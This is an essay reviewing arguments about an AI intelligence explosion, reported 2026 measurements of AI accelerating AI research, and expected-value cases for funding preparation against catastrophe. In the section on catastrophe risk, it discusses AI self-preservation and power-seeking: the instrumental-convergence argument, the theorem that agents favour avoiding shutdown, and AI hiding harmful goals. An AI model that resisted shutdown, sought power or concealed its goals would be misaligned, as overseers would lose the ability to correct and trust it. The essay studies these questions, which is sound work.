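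A measurement could become infinite without superintelligence having arrived. Suppose A is the average time an AI system works before it makes a mistake. A becomes infinite when the system's success rate reaches 100%, even if it has only risen from 99.99% on one kind of task. Superintelligence would have to excel at nearly every intellectual task, including those whose results are hard to check. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord warns that performance may level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing power.

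### Would the growth last?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he denies that anyone has given good reason to expect them to advance rapidly to a level hundreds or thousands of times higher. He points out that rapid growth is common but often stops. World population, for example, had been growing faster than exponentially, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and by 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

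Thorstad puts the burden of proof on advocates because he considers their claims extraordinary. In one model by Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, arguing that a modest advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that Turing's advantage was modest. Both replies seem right. An early success shows little about the hundredth round of improvement, and Chalmers was mildly disappointed that his commentators had not examined the thesis more closely.

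Thorstad's main positive argument is that ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving only because companies put more money and people into the research. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because easy discoveries become scarce no matter who is looking for them.

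The economist Robin Hanson made a similar point in reply to Vinge in 1998. He argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. Some people overlook this when they picture an engineer who repeatedly becomes 1% smarter, finishing the task faster each time. Schools, for example, teach the most valuable ideas early, so extra years of study bring smaller gains. Computers had already made engineers much more capable, but chips weren't improving any faster because the design problems had become harder too. Hanson expected greater intelligence to give the economy a one-time jump in output rather than permanently faster growth.

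Defenders of an explosion can accept nearly all of this, since their model already includes β. They add that the research now produces researchers. The semiconductor industry had to recruit people and raise money to offset its falling productivity, whereas a more efficient AI model lets the same hardware run a larger AI workforce. So evidence that ideas get harder to find shows only that β is above zero, and an explosion is still possible if β is below λ. Hanson's jump would also repeat with each cycle, unless later cycles brought much smaller gains. This reply does not show that an explosion is probable, because it leaves open how β will change as AI improves. Ord accepts that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from returns over a limited period without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

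Thorstad also argues from bottlenecks and physical limits. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to ten times. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, dense circuits overheat, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are good reasons to expect an S-shaped curve, but they are little help in predicting where it will flatten. Tenfold faster AI research would still bring Ord's decade of progress every year. Limits make superintelligence unlikely only if they lie close to human level. Ord notes that an explosion might indeed stall early because of poor training data or flaws in the AI that began it.

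Thorstad's last objection is that computing power has grown exponentially, while performance in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding has risen at best linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially. Ord's paper contains a reply for chess. The usual chess rating, Elo, is a logarithm of a player's strength, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. There is no agreed reason to prefer either scale. This weakens Thorstad's evidence and, equally, any claim that intelligence is growing exponentially. Evidence about what AI systems can do, and how soon, does not depend on the choice of scale.

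Overall, Thorstad succeeds against confident predictions that AI will suddenly reach thousands of times the human level of intelligence. His case is weaker against a slower and smaller explosion, in which AI moves well beyond the best human experts over several years and then levels off. This smaller explosion would still satisfy the premise if the resulting AI were far more capable than people at nearly everything.

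### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Arguments about amplification had few direct measurements to draw on until 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

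METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI. On a simple reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. People still direct the research and use the models mainly as assistants. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

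The estimate calls for caution because the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the drawback of the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreeing with many of METR's conclusions but saying it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

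Estimates of individual workers' productivity gains are much higher but much less informative. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa cautioned that this did not mean eight times as much research, since writing code is only part of the job, but argued that each researcher's effective output had plausibly more than doubled. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed. Even a correct figure for researchers would overstate the effect on the company, because experiments also need computing time.

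AI capabilities can accelerate without a feedback loop. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but Epoch AI traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new method can lift the trend once without making the next one easier to find. METR looked for the cause and found AI's contribution growing over time, which is more direct evidence of a feedback loop than acceleration alone.

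In its October safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, Google DeepMind found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and rated the risk of one as low for now. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human editing. Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal test. After 1 April, DeepMind's index of 92 benchmarks rose by 0.118 points a month, up from 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to greater investment and computing power.

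The two companies' results are closer than they look. DeepMind's index grew about 1.3 times as fast as before, which is also the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. DeepMind could not distinguish its increase from chance, but that does not rule out a real one. The companies may still differ, since they use different models, tests and ways of working.

Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reported that by the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting recursive self-improvement with the company's faster development. He meant that AI was helping people build later models, and he said human oversight remained essential. This is a much weaker claim than that a model can produce its successor alone. He may have seen newer evidence, but an interview about a company's competitive position is not a measurement, so October's report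 remains the better guide to how much had changed by then.

So the loop probably exists, at least at Anthropic, but nobody knows whether it will lead to explosive progress. A doubling of the pace could be either Hanson's one-time jump or the beginning of Ord's steep climb. Under Hanson's account, the pace would then settle at its new level, while under Ord's it would keep rising as better models took over more of the work. Repeated measurements on a fixed set of tasks, including unreleased models and generation times, could help distinguish the two.

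### Dates and odds

Forecasters have a poor record on dates. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built before the end of the twentieth century. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, extrapolating from the growth of computing speed, and later disowned both the date and the argument. Vinge said in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, a period that has a few years left. Chalmers saw such failures as a reason to be cautious about optimistic AI forecasts. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but that he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

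Failed predictions are a good reason to distrust precise dates, but a weak reason to think that a singularity will never happen. Some recent forecasts have also underestimated progress. After METR's report, the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalled that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. thezvi noted that a simple extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who spoke to the consultancy Gladstone AI in October expected such self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months unless governments intervened. They know the technology well, but people who choose to work at these companies are likely to be more optimistic about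 its progress than most.

Older surveys asked about human-level AI, which is only Chalmers's first premise. Thorstad cites two from the mid-2010s. In one, the median researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years. In the other, the median estimate was 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. These figures are upper bounds on the chance of a singularity by the same date, at least by this route, because Chalmers's extension and amplification premises must also hold. The surveys also predate most of the evidence behind current estimates.

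The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence in November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year he would have put it most of a decade away or more. After AI's rapid advance in mathematics, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Later that month, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. These forecasts are compatible because AI could automate all work gradually, without an explosion.

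Informed opinion therefore ranges from Thorstad's low but unquantified credence, through Erdil's one-in-five chance within about two years, to the view of people such as Patel, who expect AI to overtake the best experts by 2030. Some sceptics lower their estimates further because of interest rates or because we are unlikely to be living at so special a time. These forecasts cover different events and periods, so their average would have no clear meaning. The disagreement matters to the planner because the less likely a singularity is, the more likely the money must be to change its outcome. With a million lives at stake and a 20% chance of a singularity, the work matches the flood defences if it would change the outcome of one singularity in 200. If the chance is 1%, it must change one in ten.

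## How does the expected-value case for priority work?

A planner comparing preparation for a singularity with an ordinary project needs three numbers. The chance that a singularity happens is p. The amount by which the money lowers the chance of catastrophe, if a singularity does happen, is δ (the Greek letter delta). What a catastrophe would destroy, measured here in lives, is V. The expected benefit of preparing is their product:

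expected benefit = p × δ × V

The formula comes from comparing the expected loss with and without spending on preparation. Suppose a singularity ends in catastrophe with probability q if the planner does nothing, and q − δ if the planner pays for preparation. The expected loss is p × q × V without preparation and p × (q − δ) × V with it, so preparation reduces the expected loss by p × δ × V.

A common mistake is to multiply the stakes by p alone. With a 10% chance of a singularity and 8 billion people alive, that gives 800 million lives, which would put this work ahead of almost any other project. But the figure assumes that a singularity would certainly be catastrophic without the funding and certainly be safe with it. If q, the chance that a singularity is catastrophic, is 20%, the expected loss falls to 160 million lives, and $100 million might prevent only a tiny part of it.

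The flood defences, at 1,000 lives, were an easy rival to beat. A planner who can spend the money anywhere in the world has better options. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price $100 million saves 20,000 lives, and this section treats them as certain. Preparation wins if δ is greater than 20,000 ÷ (p × V):

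- With p = 10% and V = 8 billion lives, δ must exceed 1 in 40,000.
- With p = 0.1% and V = 8 billion lives, δ must exceed 1 in 400.
- With p = 10% and V = 10^16 future lives, δ must exceed 2 in 100 billion.

Counting 10^16 future lives instead of only the people now alive makes priority more than a million times easier to justify, which far outweighs a hundredfold drop in the chance of a singularity. Whether two people agree about spending may therefore depend more on whether they both count those future lives than on whether they agree about the odds of a singularity.

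The formula treats catastrophe as all or nothing and assumes that preparation changes only the risk. But preparation that slows AI down would also delay any benefits a singularity might bring, such as cures for diseases, and a full calculation would subtract the value lost to that delay.

### How likely is catastrophe?

Preparation cannot remove more risk than there is, so δ cannot exceed q. Suppose p is 10% and only living people count. The planner then needs a δ of 1 in 40,000, which means the money has to remove 1/8,000 of the risk if q is 20%, 1/400 if q is 1%, and 1/4 if q is 0.01%. If q is below 1 in 40,000, bed nets are the better choice even if preparation works perfectly.

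Most published estimates of q are far above that level. Shulman and Thornley collect several in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* In 2020 Ord gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In a 2021 report on AI that seeks power, Joseph Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that sufficiently capable systems would be feasible by 2070. He gave a more than 10% chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe by then, which implies more than 15% if the systems are feasible. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment.

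None of these numbers is quite q, because they concern human-level AI, which could arrive without an intelligence explosion. If Ord's 20% is right, but all of the danger comes from superintelligence and only half of the futures with human-level AI lead to it, then q is 40%. The estimates also predate the AI advances of 2026, and Shulman and Thornley warn that small changes in wording shifted researchers' answers implausibly in an earlier survey.

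Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes one of the main arguments behind such estimates. According to that argument, power helps with almost any goal, so an AI with goals its makers did not intend would tend to seek it, and a capable enough AI might take it from humanity permanently. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that this settles what an agent will do. Money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI systems care so little about humanity that they would permanently disempower it to gain power. Small errors in an AI's goals are not enough to establish this, since a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous.

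Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the argument in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states, each of which carries a reward. An agent that shuts down can't reach any other state, while other moves keep more states within reach. For any set of rewards, at least as many of the possible ways to arrange them among the states favour staying switched on as favour shutting down.

In reply, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. By the same theorem, most shuffled rewards now favour going to Dreamland. So either the danger has an easy solution, or counting shuffled rewards is a poor guide to behaviour. Thorstad leans towards the second view, because training does not produce random goals. Similarly, a person's decency isn't a matter of luck just because most reshufflings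 of their values would favour some crime.

This is a good reply to the theorem, but Thorstad has less to say against the worry that training will go wrong in practice. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about how a much more capable system would use real power, especially since Thorstad grants that a system with harmful goals would have a reason to hide them.

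His paper also leaves aside catastrophes that people cause with AI's help. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a data centre full of AI experts in biochemistry that invents a virus ten times deadlier and more virulent than smallpox. And a gap in the argument for a high q doesn't show that q is close to zero. A planner whom Thorstad persuades might lower q from 20% to 1%, and would then need to remove 20 times as large a share of the remaining risk. How much of that risk $100 million can remove is a separate question from how large q is.

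### Counting only the people alive today

The case for preparation can be made without counting distant generations. Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit tests that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The programme would cost less than $400 billion, and they assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points in that decade.

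The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's chance of dying in a global catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. The programme therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley apply a steep discount of 7% a year for ten years, which reduces the value to $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive now, so the programme would pass the test even if nobody else counted.

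The cut of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, since nobody has measured it. Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge set of worlds that match what we know about ours, and suggest that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their best guess is five times higher. On their cautious figures the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, so the margin is fairly thin. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, up to $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest to pandemics. The calculation therefore supports spending to prevent catastrophes in general, with AI as only one item among several.

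Jones, an economist at Stanford, looks at AI alone. He starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than annual output per person, which is about $85,000.

In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction, and cares only about their own life. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

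s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01. He assumes a risk of 1% and values a life at 180 times a year's consumption. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so s is about 1.8%.

The full model gives much larger answers. In its baseline, the 1% risk arrives after ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which brings the risk down from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results:

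| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones's 1% is the overall chance of extinction from AI, or p × q in the planner's formula. For example, a 10% chance of a singularity and a 10% chance that the singularity ends in extinction would give 1%.

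The best amount to spend can also be zero. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar of spending in the baseline buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If the risk were 0.1%, it would buy only about 30 cents' worth, so it would be better not to spend it. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP; it was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, which allow any risk from 0 to 2% and almost any level of effectiveness. Because nobody knows how well money reduces this risk, the 33% should not be read as the chance that spending would be wasted.

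For the planner, both calculations use a low standard of cost-effectiveness, because they compare safety with the ordinary spending of Americans, at $7 million to $10 million for each life saved. Bed nets save a life for $5,000. If Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme lowers the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. With their more optimistic figure of 0.5 points, the cost is $16,000 each. Bed nets are cheaper in both cases, though they could hardly absorb $400 billion at $5,000 per life saved.

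The AI part of the programme might do better than the average. To match bed nets, its $10 billion would have to save 2 million lives by lowering the overall chance of 5 billion deaths by 1 in 2,500. If p is 10%, δ would have to be 1 in 250. So the case that counts only living people gives governments a good reason to spend more than they do. But neither calculation provides the estimate of δ needed to judge whether preparation also deserves priority over the best ordinary projects.

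### Counting future generations

The long-run version of the case gives V a far larger value. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars, and if each could support 10^10 people, there would be room for 10^23 at a time. More than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second that settling it is delayed.

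Bostrom concludes from this that people who want as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed in developing technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose almost none of the possible good lives, whereas extinction would lose all of them. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

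The answer changes for people who care only about those who already exist or will exist anyway. If none of them will live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person. Bostrom calls preventing this very important but not "completely dominating", since poverty and disease cause losses on a similar scale. But he adds that a singularity, or a breakthrough in life extension, might let some people alive now live for an enormously long time, and he thinks it would be overconfident to give this less than a 1% chance. Those people would have a reason to want advanced technology soon, because they may die waiting for it, but they would have to balance speed against safety. The size of V can therefore affect whether a planner pays to slow AI down, as well as how much.

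Bostrom assumed a more modest future in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. For people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He did not present it as an absolute principle, because people have other moral aims too.

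*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) turned this line of thought into a general thesis. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future, which starts roughly a century from now. On this view, the best options in the most important decisions are all close to the best for the far future, and most of their benefit falls there. Greaves and MacAskill also use bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, as the standard for good done in the near future.

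Their estimates of the number of future lives range from 10^14, if humanity stays on Earth for a million years, to 10^45, if digital minds spread across the Milky Way. The largest possibilities account for most of the expected number of lives. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10^32 lives to that number, no matter how the remaining 99.99% probability is divided among smaller futures.

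Many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley add that governments could not act on this premise, because voters would soon remove any government that accepted huge costs for tiny reductions in risk. Such a government might build underground colonies of people trained to restart civilisation and pay researchers to stay out of slightly dangerous fields, while cutting pensions, medical care and parks to fund both. Partly for this reason, Shulman and Thornley recommend that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they expect to reduce existential risk by almost as much as acting on the premise would.

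The long-run case also seems to assume that the value of the world is a sum, so that twice as many equally good lives are twice as valuable. Someone who cares about average welfare would disagree. Suppose 10 billion people have a welfare of 1. Raising them all to 2 brings the average to 2, but adding new people at 1.5 leaves the average below 1.5, however many are added. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, reply that the average must also include everyone the choice doesn't affect, such as past people, animals and perhaps distant aliens.

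A large enough background population reverses the result. Suppose we add 10^15 creatures with a welfare of 0. Helping the 10 billion people now raises the average from 0.00001 to 0.00002, but creating a trillion new people raises it to about 0.0015. In such a world, the number of future people matters to an averager almost as much as to someone who adds up the total, as long as the new lives are better than the background average. This reply won't persuade people who think nobody loses anything by never being born. They can set V at about 8 billion, so the long-run version of the case adds very little for them.

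### Does the danger ever pass?

A planner who counts every future life still has to estimate how many there will be, because averting one catastrophe saves the distant future only if no later catastrophe destroys it. Thorstad calls it a mistake to ignore this. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting another billion years, the risk of extinction has to stay below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk in this century at 15–20%. Achieving even Bostrom's cut of a millionth of a percentage point over the whole billion years would take an enormous and lasting improvement in safety.

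People today have more control over the risk in their own century. If every later century has the same risk, r, humanity can expect to last for (1 − r) ÷ r more centuries. At r = 20% that is only four. With a billion people per century, as in Bostrom's example, the numbers of future lives and the planner's break-even points are as follows:

| Risk in every later century | Expected future lives | δ needed if p = 10% |
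|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1% | 100 billion | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 trillion | 1 in 5 million |
| None for a billion years | 10^16 | 1 in 50 billion |

If the risk stays at 20%, the expected number of future lives is smaller than the number of people alive now, so the long-run version of the case is no stronger than the version that counts only living people. Stressing how dangerous the world is may therefore weaken the case for making it safer, unless the danger is temporary.

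Thorstad uses a 2017 estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie to show how large the effect is. They considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In their most favourable model, this would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. If other dangers bring the total risk to 20% a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If, in addition, the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for good health charities. Work on AI faces the same problem, because a world that survives a singularity could still have a nuclear war.

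Thorstad adds that the number of people the Earth could support is a poor guide to how many will live on it. Fertility is falling almost everywhere, and in one projection he cites, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will be born, even without a catastrophe. With V at 30 billion, the planner needs a δ of 1 in 150,000. But such projections are ordinary forecasts extended over many centuries, and a singularity is the kind of event that would make them wrong. If it produced digital minds that count morally, their numbers would not depend on human birth rates. He acknowledges that his argument makes such minds more important to the long-run case.

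The philosopher Christian Tarsney calls the difficulty of predicting distant effects the "epistemic challenge" to longtermism, and he built a model in which the effects of an act fade. In Thorstad's restatement, a planner can spend a million dollars on a guaranteed gain of 10,000 years of healthy life, or on making humanity slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years. After that, humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. But each year there is a small chance, r, that extinction wipes out whatever the money achieved, so the fraction of the effect left after t years is e^(−rt).

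The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, because a sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius. Adding up the value over all future years gives a total roughly proportional to 1 ÷ r⁴, where r is the yearly risk, so if the risk is ten times lower, the future is worth 10,000 times as much. In Tarsney's model, the long-run option has the higher expected value if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. At that threshold, half the effect is gone after about 5,000 years.

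Thorstad considers settlement at a tenth of light speed too optimistic, because colonists would fill one planet before moving on to the next. He slows the expansion 20-fold, so humanity reaches 8,000 times fewer stars by any given date. Because expected value is inversely proportional to the fourth power of risk, the risk has to fall only about ninefold to compensate, to roughly 0.15% a century. That is hard to achieve if risk is near 20% now, but easy if civilisation becomes secure.

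Longtermists usually reply that today's danger is temporary. *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill, 2020) describes two such views. On the "Time of Perils" view, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before gaining the wisdom to handle that power, and the risk will fall once humanity becomes wiser or spreads to other planets. On the "Value Lock-In" view, some technology, probably superintelligence, will let whoever controls it preserve their values indefinitely. MacAskill agrees that if extinction risk stays high for ever, we lose the reason to think that reducing it is enormously valuable.

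Lock-in gives work on a singularity an advantage over work on asteroids or epidemics. A singularity that went well might remove many other dangers, and its results might last, whereas surviving an epidemic leaves those dangers in place. But this is a hope, and the reply depends on the risk falling, which is as speculative as anything else in the argument. Thorstad also points out that later generations would have to keep the risk low, and a few careless ones could undo the work of all the rest.

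However, the planner does not have to be confident that the danger will pass. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a well-managed singularity would make humanity safe for a billion years, and a 99% chance that the risk would stay at 20% a century. The first possibility contributes 10^14 expected lives and the second only about 4 billion, so the break-even δ is 2 in a billion. In this case, Thorstad's corrections raise the break-even δ a hundredfold but leave it extremely low. Nearly all of the expected value comes from a future that the planner gives only a 1% chance, even if the singularity goes well.

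## Should a tiny chance of an enormous outcome decide what we do?

If the planner counts 10^16 future lives, preparing for a singularity beats saving 20,000 people with bed nets as long as the $100 million has more than a 1 in 500 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. The arithmetic is right, but many people would refuse the trade. Either they are mistaken, or expected value is the wrong rule for chances this small.

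### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tells Pascal that if he hands over his wallet, the mugger will bring him ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of that and declines. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, Pascal declines again because he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

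The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal values every happy day equally, however many he already has. He puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep any promise, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises 10^18 days in return. Pascal's expected gain is

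10^−16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal can't find a flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. A lower probability would not have helped, because the mugger names the reward after hearing the odds. The reward is also finite, so the paradoxes of infinity don't explain the problem. Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier. In his version, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people, according to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*.

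When the mugger offered money, Pascal lowered the probability as the promise grew. This was a good defence, because a bigger promise never raises the expected value if the mugger is at least ten times less likely to deliver ten times as many days. But Pascal later gave it up by assigning a single probability to all promises, however large. The defence works well against strangers, who can easily name a bigger number. It is weaker against the long-run case for preparing for a singularity, because the number of future lives there comes from estimates of how long the Earth will stay habitable or how many stars people could reach.

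*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) also drops the mugger's claim to magical powers. This mugger asks for a pint of beer and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday act will affect it, so Pascal can no longer refuse by calling the mugger a liar.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good beats any certain modest good. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Ranking options by expected value leads to fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit, because the gamble has the higher expected value if V is greater than v ÷ ε.

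*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that fanaticism is harder to reject than it sounds. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
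|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every swap looks like an excellent deal, yet someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. A fanatic has to say that the last ticket is better than the first, at least if the final prize is large enough. Anyone else has two options. One is to refuse some swap because no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a slightly lower chance of winning it, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. The other is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who does that can approve of every swap and still prefer the first ticket to the last, but might pay a small fee for each swap and then pay again to get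 the first ticket back.

Timidity has implausible consequences when lives are at stake, even though it looks like common sense. Suppose a timid planner thinks a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. Beckstead and Thomas start with the first option and change it in small steps. The first step replaces it with a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 0.1% chance of saving 999, which is surely an improvement. Each later step multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 steps, the planner has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. To remain timid, the planner must reject at least one of these steps, although each saves ten times as many people in 99% of the cases where the original rescue would have succeeded and only one fewer in the rest.

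### The case for fanaticism, and its price

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, though he shares the feeling that it is wrong. In his main example, someone can give $2,000 to a bed-net charity and save one life for certain, or fund research into computers that might run minds forever in the far future, with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice however small the chance. He gives little weight to the intuition against it because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

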